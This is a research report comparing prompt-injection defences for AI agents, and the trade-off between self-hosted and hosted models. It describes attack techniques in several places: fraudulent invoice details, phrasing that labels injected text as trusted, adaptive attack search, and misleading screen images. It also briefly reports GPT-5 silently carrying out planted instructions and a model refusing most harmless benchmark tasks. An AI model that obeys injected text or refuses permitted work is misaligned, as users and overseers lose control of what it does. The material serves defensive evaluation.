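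Hu and colleagues call the design secure by design, but acknowledge that it provides no formal guarantees. By the definitions used here, it is a probabilistic defence with an unusually narrow channel. It also costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. False information may be more dangerous than a disguised command, because it looks like the kind of hint the acting agent needs. For example, a supplier's name and a new account number fit easily into 100 characters.

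The two bug-fixing tests are roughly comparable because they used the same model and overlapping sets of problems, and several of the same researchers worked on both. Strict types lowered the completion rate by 23 percentage points, while free-text hints didn't lower it at all. On this kind of work, a deployer would therefore give up about 23 points of completion to make an injected command impossible instead of unlikely.

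**ATrust relaxes the guarantee further.** At first, it trusts only the user's request. Whenever a tool returns text, a small trained model splits it into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, taking into account what has already been accepted. The agent receives the related pieces, which are also used to judge later text. For example, if a website sends a verification code that the agent needs to log in, ATrust can pass it on. CaMeL can't adapt its plan in this way, and it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in the same tests.

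ATrust also adds little overhead, using only 9% to 16% more tokens than an undefended agent. But its "trust boundary" is the output of a classifier, so text becomes trusted when a model labels it relevant. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, standard attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 3.6% of the time. An automated search for better attacks raised the success rate to 8.3%. Simply adding a sentence that described the information as trusted and useful raised it to 12.1%.

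Better training might lower those figures, and Zhang and Lu suggest adding adversarial examples. But it wouldn't remove the underlying problem that relevant text can be untrustworthy. If a clerk asks the finance assistant to pay today's invoices, an attacker's invoice with false bank details is highly relevant to the task.

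## How much task performance restricted agents lose

Published measurements of how much task performance agents lose under structural guarantees range from a few percentage points of completed tasks to all of them. Much of that variation comes from how often an agent has to read something before it can choose its next step, and from how good its planner is.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

The best-known figure comes from CaMeL, a system in which a planner writes a program and an interpreter checks where each value came from. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Many companies that worry about fraud would accept a completion rate seven percentage points lower and pay nearly three times as much.

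Other researchers who later ran CaMeL got much worse results. In *Trident* (2026), which introduces a rival design, CaMeL completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 82.5% and 86.6% for undefended agents. FIDES completed even fewer in the same tests, 25.8% and 38.1%, when nobody could approve the calls it blocked. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models from 2026 on a held-out part of AgentDojo. The models averaged 41.0% with CaMeL and 71.5% undefended. *SecureGARD* (2026) reports about 30% for CaMeL with each of two models.

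These teams all had their own designs to promote, and CaMeL is easy to set up badly. Its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs the format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL reached reasonable completion rates only after the researchers added a full description of what each tool returns, as CaMeL's developers had also done. A rerun without those descriptions would understate what CaMeL can do. The choice of model probably matters too, since o3 reasons at length before writing code and GPT-4.1 doesn't.

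CaMeL can't change its plan after reading something, but that explains only part of its losses. With GPT-4.1, the undefended agent in the *Trident* tests completed 80 of the 97 tasks and CaMeL completed 41, a loss of 39. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by hand and found that the choice of actions depends on the data in only 20 of the 97. At least 19 of the lost tasks therefore had steps that a planner could have listed in advance. With Sonnet 4.5, the loss was also 39 tasks.

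### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A task is data-dependent if the agent can't know which actions it needs until it has read outside material. *Trident* grades requests by how much the actions depend on that material. A request to tell Jane you'll be 15 minutes late doesn't depend on it at all. A request to finish the pending jobs in Jane's email about Saturday's buffet specifies the sender and the subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only the source of the instructions, and no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added.

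Such tasks are common in ordinary office work:

- A manager forwards a caterer's email about a team event and asks the assistant to take care of whatever it asks for. That might mean a payment, a reply, a list of dietary needs or all of them.
- The assistant pays an invoice for more than $500, and the bank emails a one-time code to confirm the payment. The assistant has to open a message that didn't exist when it started.
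- A colleague sends the summary of a meeting and asks the user to share it with someone else and schedule a follow-up. The user tells the assistant to deal with it.

An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads to complete any of these tasks, which gives an attacker a place to add a malicious one.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn entirely from tasks like these. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, and average 7.1 steps. Each includes at least one third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. The table shows completion rates without an attack. Progent is the checkpoint that applies rules to each tool call. DRIFT plans in advance, but a model reviews any departure and may allow it.

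| Model | Undefended | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 0% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 76.7% | 0% | 12.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.3% | 0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |

The last three rows come from the tests by Li, Ma and colleagues. On AgentDojo, the same three models completed about 75% of tasks with either Progent or DRIFT, slightly more than without a defence. On AgentDyn, they averaged 9.7% with Progent and 38.9% with DRIFT. A deployer who had looked only at AgentDojo would have concluded that neither defence reduced task performance.

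CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tried, because it can't add steps to its plan. Progent has no fixed plan, but it also failed, because the model that writes its policies struggled to assign the right permissions to so many tools, 33 per task on average. The model's mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports similar results for two smaller models, which completed 18.3% of tasks with DRIFT and under 7% with Progent.

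With newer models, the undefended agents in the table improved from about 52% to more than 70%, while CaMeL stayed at zero, so the performance lost in exchange for its guarantee grew by about 20 points.

AgentDyn's headline results use older models because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack, although completion rates for newer models show the same pattern. The benchmark has only 60 tasks, so each is worth 1.7 points, and the gap between 6.7% and 15.0% is five tasks. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as small and still far from real conditions.

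The most important limitation is that the researchers told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. A real deployer could let the agent ask, which can greatly change the result. *Trident* includes a benchmark of 45 office-style tasks, 43 of which let untrusted content determine part of the plan. With Sonnet 4.5 and attacks under way, FIDES completed 3.3% of these tasks on its own and 75.2% when a person could approve blocked calls. It asked for approval about 1.5 times per run, so the improvement required a person's attention.

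On the same benchmark, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed. A person could have approved many of the blocked calls, so CaMeL's score of about 10% is low partly because no one was available to approve them.

Trident is designed to let the plan change while keeping the restriction. Its planner can query a quarantined model but receives only answers from a fixed range, such as yes or no, and ordinary code counts how many bits of information the planner has received this way. Another model writes the policies from the user's request alone. Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the 45 tasks, depending on the model, with about one approval per run. Undefended agents completed 20% to 68% under the same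 attacks, because many of them did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

That comparison favours restriction only for a deployer who is under attack. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, the undefended agent completed about 86% of the tasks and Trident completed 60.7%. Trident also did badly on the 18 tasks where the right actions depend on the content, completing 22% to 41% of attacked runs. Of 48 failures examined, only one happened because the agent needed text that the design keeps hidden. In 27 others, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and a stronger planner might avoid such mistakes without weakening the restriction.

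### Planning every branch in advance

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL's fixed plans to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents seem like the worst case for a fixed plan because they normally look again after every click, and Hu and colleagues argue that designs which plan first can struggle with long interactive work of this kind. In the adapted system, the planner never sees the screen. It writes one long program with branches for the situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a page that hasn't loaded. As the program runs, a quarantined model checks the screen for these situations, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

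These plans average 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo. About half of each of the larger plans never runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs, the researchers report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improving a small open model's by up to 19%.

The 57% figure is based on 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. The restricted agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five tries, but only 31 (28%) on its first try. Counting the best of five is reasonable if something can recognise the successful attempt and undo the others, which isn't the case for an assistant that sends emails or pays invoices.

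The 19% gain is relative, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%, and the restricted agent had three tries. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. Without those, the undefended small model solved 60 tasks, while the restricted agent solved 77 in three tries and 51 on its first. So a deployer who runs the agent once should expect a small loss. The loss is small probably because a frontier model wrote the plans while the small model only handled the screen.

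Foerster and colleagues found that the planner mattered much more than the model reading the screen. When they kept the method and swapped in three very different screen-reading models, results on one set of tasks differed by at most 3.3 points. When they compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved the most, with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Weaker planners left out fallback branches or had no good strategy for complicated programs. Even with a perfect plan, an attacker can use a misleading image to steer the agent down the wrong branch.

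### Checking actions instead of plans

A deployer can avoid the planning problem by letting the agent plan freely and checking each action just before it runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. One component drafts an action, a gate made of ordinary code approves or refuses it, another component runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once, so a hijacked agent can't get a harmless file approved and then swap in a different one.

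With no controls, 98.3% of 117 disguised forbidden commands ran. The gate and the other controls cut this to 30.8%, and an operating-system sandbox, which limits where the agent can write, cut it to 7.7%. These figures assume the worst case, in which every request for approval is granted. A large part of the protection therefore came from plain isolation, which a deployer could use without the rest of the architecture.

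The full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate actions, or 11.1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer folders than the gate did, so an administrator might prevent some of them by making the two sets of folder permissions match.

Jing's 11.1% isn't comparable with the losses on AgentDojo or AgentDyn, because it counts single actions rather than whole tasks. If each action had an independent 11.1% chance of being refused, an agent would get through a seven-step task without a refusal only 44% of the time. In practice, refusals are concentrated in certain kinds of task. An agent that works in its own folder might never have an action refused, while one that has to update files elsewhere might fail every time.

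### What a stronger planner recovers

CaMeL is harder for a model to use than an ordinary agent design, because the model has to write a correct program for data it can't see. Small models are bad at this. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several restricted designs on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The undefended agents completed 59.4% of tasks on average, and CaMeL completed 24.9%. With eight of the models, more than 15% of CaMeL's final programs wouldn't run. With the worst model, the share was 68%, because in those cases it returned no code.

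A weak model and a strict design therefore compound. If u is the share of tasks a model completes without restrictions and r is the fraction of those it keeps under them, then

completion under restrictions = u × r

With CaMeL, r was about 92% in the original result with o3, 51% and 54% in the *Trident* reruns with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and 42% for the models that Xu and colleagues tested. A company that moves to a small model lowers u, and if it also adopts CaMeL, it gets a lower r than it would with a strong model. Based on the best published results, it might expect to keep nine tenths of that lower u but actually keep four tenths.

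Weak models can reduce security as well as performance. Progent relies on the agent's own model to write its security policy, and for 14 of the 15 models, that policy let some attacks through. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using fixed rules to derive the policy from the tool descriptions. None of the 13,935 attempted attacks on their design succeeded, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack. A small model can therefore have a strong security guarantee, but its planning still limits what it gets done. In 43% of the failures, the plan left out an action that the task needed.

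With much stronger models the loss shrinks but doesn't disappear. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* measures CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that one agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, though a stronger model doesn't always lose less. The paper's other test, a version of AgentDojo, is harder to interpret because Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps after recognising a benchmark full of attacks.

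The open-weight results are less encouraging. Of three models tested on AgentDojo, GLM-5.2 scored highest without a defense (79.3%) but lowest with CaMeL (33.1%). A strong general model isn't necessarily good at writing CaMeL's programs, so a deployer has to test the combination of model and defense it plans to use.

Stronger models also gain less security from restriction, because they already resist most standard attacks. On a third benchmark, Li, Ma and colleagues found that attacks planted in outside material succeeded 7.6% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.6. CaMeL halved this to 3.8% but lowered task completion from 84.5% to 63.3%. Losing 21 percentage points of task completion to stop about one standard attack in 26 is not worthwhile unless the deployer expects much better attackers than the test used, as supporters of restriction do.

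Li, Ma and colleagues propose using software to search for a separate set of controls for each model and type of work. The controls they found for AgentDojo transferred unchanged to AgentDyn, where agents completed 75.0% of tasks, slightly more than without a defence, and no standard attack succeeded. This is the best result on AgentDyn described here, but some of the controls ask a model to judge whether an action is safe. Like Twin Agent and ATrust, the method recovers lost task performance partly by accepting protection that is probable rather than guaranteed. Li, Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker only against a different set of controls, which the same method had found for GLM-5.2 on another benchmark. That attacker raised the success rate from 10.7% to 17.9% within sixteen tries by revising each attempt.

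### Tokens, money and time

Restricted agents also use more computation, mostly because they call more models or repeat failed steps. *ActGuard* (2026) also measures running time on AgentDyn.

| Design | Test | Overhead compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 15 open-weight models | 3.3 times the tokens |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4-Flash | Twice the cost, four times the time |
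| CaMeL, adapted to screens | OSWorld | 1.9 times the tokens |
| FIDES, adapted to screens | OSWorld | 29.6 times the tokens |
| Trident | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 10 times the money |
| Trident | AgentDojo, Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7 times the money |
| Jing's gate | Commands and files | No tokens |

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, so a deployer would have paid double there and gotten no work done. FIDES was so expensive on OSWorld because it calls the planner at every step with the whole history, whereas CaMeL calls it once. Jing's gate is ordinary code and doesn't call a model.

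Token costs are small for office work. In the *Trident* tests with GPT-4.1, an AgentDojo run cost 1.2 cents with no defense, 3.4 cents with CaMeL and 11.9 cents with Trident. Given the completion rates, that is roughly 1.5, 8 and 18 cents per completed task. If a clerk has to finish each task the agent fails, the clerk's time will probably cost more than the tokens. Failed tasks should therefore be a deployer's main concern, unless the volume is huge or someone is waiting for the answer.

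### Evidence that would settle the matter

AgentDojo can no longer settle this disagreement. *APPA* (2026) leaves it out because frontier models already resist all of its standard attacks and its tasks end too soon to show whether an agent can recover after a control blocks it. AgentDyn has the right kind of task, but its attacks are weak and there is no one the agent can ask for approval. A better test would give the strongest current models one attempt at each of a set of long, data-dependent tasks, against attackers who adapt to the defence. It would report task completion with zero, one and unlimited approvals. Someone other than the designers would also need to set up each defence, because CaMeL's results vary so much between teams.

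If a strict design came within about ten points of the undefended agent on that test, with no more than one approval per task, lost performance would be a weak argument for unrestricted agents. If the strict designs stayed near zero without approvals while undefended agents kept improving, restriction would make sense only for work with predictable steps or very high stakes.

Even that test wouldn't tell a particular company what it would lose, because the answer depends on its mix of work. Let p be the share of its tasks that are data-dependent, d the loss on those tasks and f the loss on the rest. Then

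expected loss = p × d + (1 − p) × f

For the loss on tasks that are not data-dependent (f), this estimate uses 13 points, roughly CaMeL's loss with the two strongest models. For the loss on data-dependent tasks (d), it uses 73 points, CaMeL's loss on AgentDyn with GLM-5.2. These figures come from different benchmarks, so the results are rough. If 5% of tasks are data-dependent, as Costa and colleagues found for AgentDojo's email, calendar and file tasks, the expected loss is 16 points. If 43% are, as they found for banking and Slack tasks, it is 39 points.

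A company can estimate p without building anything. It can take a month of past requests and check whether the clerk could have written down every step of each one before opening any messages.

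## What smaller and self-hosted models cost and protect

A deployer can also give up capability by choosing a different model. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, so that patient records never reach an outside company, is limited to models it can download and run.

### What the deployer gets

Self-hosting requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that training produced. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two benefits that amount to guarantees. No data goes back to the model's developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw a model already in use.

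The first guarantee holds only if nothing else on the system sends data out. The hospital's agent may put a patient's details in a search query when it looks up a drug interaction on the web, and an outside logging service may receive the whole conversation.

The second guarantee helps anyone who has to validate a system before using it. A hosted product may pass some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's does with Fable 5.1, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same until the deployer replaces it. But that copy also doesn't get better at resisting attacks, and attackers can practise on an identical one for as long as they like.

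Self-hosting doesn't make a model's answers correct or stop the model from following planted instructions. It also removes some protection, because a developer can run its monitoring and classifiers only on models it hosts. Mythos 5 depended on such safeguards to resist attacks in Anthropic's browser tests. A hospital that downloads a model has to build its own safeguards.

The hospital also has to keep the machines secure, and slow patching is getting more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox browser. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned public security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Nothing suggests that software for running AI models is exempt, so a small IT department may protect the records less well than the outside company would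 have.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A deployer that rules out Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind.

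Other measurements give longer lags:

- In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July.
- On tests with private questions, it is eight to ten months, against four to six on public ones. These figures come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks.
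- For models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated six to twelve months in August 2025. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

The last of these may be the relevant one for a small organisation, because open-weight models can be very large. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone need about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card has 32. Amazon also optimised Ergo for its own chips, so it isn't clear how easily other companies can run it. A clinic that can afford only one or two cards can't run either of the models in Raschka's comparison.

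### Months and points

The gap in test scores depends heavily on the type of work. Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and its rivals when it released the model. The two tests marked "held-out" use Amazon's own tasks, which it kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
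| Coding, public (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Coding, held-out (AI SWE) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Very long tasks, held-out | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

The open-weight models match or beat Opus 5.5 on office automation and the public coding test. On the held-out coding test, Ergo scores 20 points lower than Opus 5.5 and Kimi scores 27 points lower. Scores on public questions may overstate the open-weight models' ability, which would be consistent with their longer lag on private tests, though the two coding tests probably also differ in difficulty.

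Very long tasks show why a lag in months can be more informative than a gap in points. Ergo trails Fable 5.2 by 52 points, but it is well ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model that scored only 5.7 and that many companies were paying for half a year ago. The gap is large because the best closed models improved so quickly. The best scores on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test similarly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month. At that pace, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. On a test where the top score has stopped rising, the same lag might mean no gap at all.

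Measuring the gap in months is more useful when a deployer is deciding whether to wait, or already knows what an older model could do. A company that was happy with the best hosted model of last spring can probably self-host something as good today. If the work has to be done now, it is better to measure the gap in points. Ergo fails about four in five very long tasks, which matters to a deployer with such tasks however quickly Ergo is catching up.

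The lag also depends on the timing of releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it matched had changed.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts months into length of task. If the longest task that closed models can handle doubles every D months, and open-weight models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

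2^(L / D)

Mozilla estimates L at 4.4 months and D at 5.5, which gives a factor of 1.74. It concludes that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. That conclusion is generous, because the underlying measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and few companies would accept an assistant that failed at half of its eight-hour tasks.

### When a cheaper model saves money

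Amazon reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of its held-out coding tasks at $1.41 per task, while Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI sensibly advises buyers to compare cost per accepted result, including retries and human review.

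Suppose a person has to finish every task the model fails, at a cost of H dollars. The expected cost per task is then

Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346 × H

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147 × H

The two cost the same when H is about $64. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, Ergo is cheaper only when it takes less than about 40 minutes to notice and repair a failure. Ergo would often be the better buy for work that is easy to check, such as code with good automatic tests, but probably not when the failure is a subtle error in a payment system.

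AISI found savings that varied even more. On cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Those prices are for renting the open-weight models from their developers. A deployer with its own machines pays for them even when they are idle. If a server costs $20,000 a month and handles 2,000 tasks, each task costs $10, which would erase most of DeepSeek's saving.

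### Clinical records

Clinical records are one of the strongest reasons to self-host, and much of the work with them is simple. A typical task is to extract the diagnosis, medication and next appointment date from a discharge letter. The letter contains all the information the model needs, and the task requires no long plan. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive automation, and this task is a good example.

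A hospital can't learn from general benchmarks how accurate a model will be on its own letters, so it needs to compare the self-hosted and hosted models directly. It can give both models the same letters and check their output against answers that clinicians agreed on beforehand. If the rules forbid sending real letters to a hosted model, the hospital can remove the identifying details or have clinicians write realistic substitutes.

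Small samples won't settle the choice. Suppose that in a test of 200 letters, the hosted model gets 12 right that the local model gets wrong, and the local model gets 6 right that the hosted model gets wrong. The hosted model is ahead by 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7. With 1,000 letters and the same proportions, it runs from about 1 to 5.

The average can also hide the errors that matter most. Overlooking the "no" in "no known allergies" is more dangerous than misspelling a surgeon's name, so a hospital should count dangerous errors separately. It could reasonably accept a few more harmless errors in exchange for keeping the records on its own machines.

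### Whether weaker models resist attacks or just fail at them

A deployer who compares attack success rates may conclude that a weaker model is safer. These results from Li and colleagues are for agents with no added defence on AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks force an agent to change its plan. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist injection.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
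|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Attackers succeeded about a third as often against Llama as against GPT-4o. But Llama completed only a tenth of its legitimate tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's tasks for the same reasons. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the same attack success rate but completed six times as many legitimate tasks as Llama, which is much better evidence that it resisted the attacks.

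It helps to split the attack success rate, a, into three parts:

a = r × h × c

Here r is the chance that the agent gets far enough to read the planted text, h is the chance that the text then persuades it, and c is the chance that a persuaded agent manages to carry out the attack. Only h measures resistance. Suppose a weak agent has r = 30%, h = 80% and c = 50%. Its attack success rate is the product of the three, 12%, although the text persuades it four times in five when it reads it. A strong agent with r = 90%, h = 44% and c = 95% is much harder to persuade, but its attack success rate is about 38%.

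Made-up numbers like these can't show which part explains Llama's result.

Li and colleagues kept the attacker's goals simple so that agents could achieve them, which suggests that Llama often got stuck before it reached the planted text. A deployer who switched to a better model or wrote clearer tool descriptions would raise r and c, and attacks would succeed more often unless h also fell.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to separating resistance from inability. *Readable Before Actionable* compares models that had similar accuracy, at least 90%, on harmless versions of the attack prompts. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen-2.5 7B, 42.5% against Qwen-2.5 14B, and 27.1% against Llama 3.1 8B. Since all three models did well on the harmless versions, inability can't easily explain these differences, and Llama 3.1 8B probably does resist the attacks better.

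*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gave 13 models the same web pages in several formats. Attacks worked 3.9% of the time on plain text but only 0.2% of the time on raw server responses. In many cases the attacks failed only because the models didn't produce a usable answer. A deployer who cleans up the input to help a small model process it could therefore make the model easier to hijack.

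Being more capable doesn't make a model resist planted instructions either. In *INFUSE*'s tests (2026), GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions alongside the user's request, as if they were a necessary part of the job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work got done would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

### Whether smaller models are easier to hijack

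Size alone is a poor guide to how well a model resists prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tests seven open-weight models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, on safety notices for pilots. Attacks succeeded 53% to 64% of the time against each model, with no trend by size. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, small models were the most vulnerable (4.2%), but medium models (0.6%) were less vulnerable than large ones (1.2%).

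In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), however, where models ranked search results, attacks tended to work better on larger models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. *Silent Egress* (2026) suggests that a model that follows instructions and uses tools more reliably will also do so for an attacker. Its experiments didn't test this explanation, because they used only a small Qwen model.

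Training seems to matter more than size for resisting attacks. Dziemian and colleagues concluded this from their public competition, and Meta SecAlign supports it, since retraining changed Llama's behaviour without changing its size. The laboratories that have worked hardest on this training mostly keep their weights private. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, leading open-weight models almost never withstood strong automated attackers, while Gemini 4 Argon usually did. A deployer that self-hosts today can therefore expect much weaker resistance to attacks, even if its model is only three months behind in general capability.

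Attackers can also practise on an exact copy of any model they can download, with no monitoring and full access to its internal workings. They may not need to know which model the deployer uses. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average.

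A self-hosted agent that reads strangers' text therefore needs a structural defence at least as much as a hosted one. Narisetty and colleagues added Progent's checkpoint to their self-hosted Qwen2.5-7B agent, which cut the attack success rate about sixfold, to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to get around the checkpoint succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they didn't try an automated search for attacks using the model's weights.

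### Keeping data private with a hosted model

Many providers promise by contract not to store customers' data or train on it. That may satisfy a regulator without self-hosting, but it isn't a structural guarantee, because the provider's machines still handle readable text.

Confidential computing can offer a structural security guarantee. The processor encrypts the memory of a running program so that the machine's owner and its other software can't read it. Before sending anything, the deployer's software asks for an attestation, which is a statement identifying exactly which program is running, signed with a key built into the chip. If the program matches a version the deployer trusts, the two sides agree on an encryption key and the deployer sends its data. A provider can protect its model's weights in the same way, so a hospital could in principle use a closed model without the provider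 seeing the hospital's data or the hospital seeing the weights.

The hospital then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program inside the protected memory. Attestation confirms which program is running, but that program could still leak patients' records by writing them to an ordinary log. Flaws in the chip and physical tampering can also defeat the protection. The provider can still withdraw the model, which it couldn't do with a downloaded copy. But if a deployer's only concern is the provider reading its data, confidential computing could remove most of the reason to accept a weaker model.

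A deployer can also split the work, as CaMeL allows, so that a hosted planner receives the request and a small local model reads the records. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner mattered much more than the reading model. If the same holds here, this split puts the weaker model where it does the least damage. The request still goes to the provider, so staff would have to keep patients' names out of it.

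Neither the split design nor encrypted memory makes a model better at ignoring planted instructions. The split design limits what those instructions can do, but encrypted memory does not, because it protects an agent's work whether or not the agent has been hijacked.

### A test that would settle the choice

A deployer needs to compare the best model it can run on hardware it can afford with the best hosted model its rules allow, including any that run under confidential computing. Published comparisons usually compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one instead. The deployer should test both of its candidates on the same private tasks, taken from its own work, with the same tools and restrictions.

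The attack tests should record how often each agent reached the planted text and include a control in which the user asks for the same action the attacker wants. If the local model moves a file when its user asks but not when an attacker does, it is resisting the attack. If it can't move the file for either of them, its attack success rate is low because it lacks the ability, and the rate is likely to rise when the model is upgraded. Testers should also be able to practise their attacks on the downloaded weights, since real attackers can.

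If the local model came within a few points of the hosted model on completed tasks and was no easier to persuade, there would be little reason to send sensitive data to a provider. If it did the work as well but was much easier to persuade, the deployer could still self-host if a structural defence covered every consequential action. If it failed at much of the work, confidential computing or a split design would be worth the extra effort.

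## Whether the guarantees hold in practice

Planted instructions don't work on a check written in ordinary code. But the check depends on labels, policies and software that people supply, and a mistake in any of them can let an attack through. A deployer who accepts fewer completed tasks in exchange for a structural guarantee should know what could void it.

### What a proof promises

Researchers have recently defined security against prompt injection precisely enough to prove that some designs have it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys the text it reads. The real agent is "relatively secure" if all of its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

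Suppose Ana lets her assistant send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. If Eve sends an email ordering the assistant to share it, she learns only what she could have learned by asking for a meeting, so this isn't a failure under the definition. It would be a failure if her email also got the assistant to include a password reset code.

More formally, take two runs of an agent, r₁ and r₂, in which the private data are s₁ and s₂. The runs leak the difference between s₁ and s₂ if the attacker does the same thing in both but observes something different:

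act(r₁) = act(r₂) and obs(r₁) ≠ obs(r₂)

The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak such a difference, two runs of the reference agent with the same memory and trusted inputs leak it too.

Dongol used proof-checking software to show that one simple rule meets this definition. Before the agent first reads untrusted text, the rule permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. If the agent read Eve's email first and lost its sending tool later, an injection in the email could trigger the tool in between. The proof holds no matter what the model treats as an instruction, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

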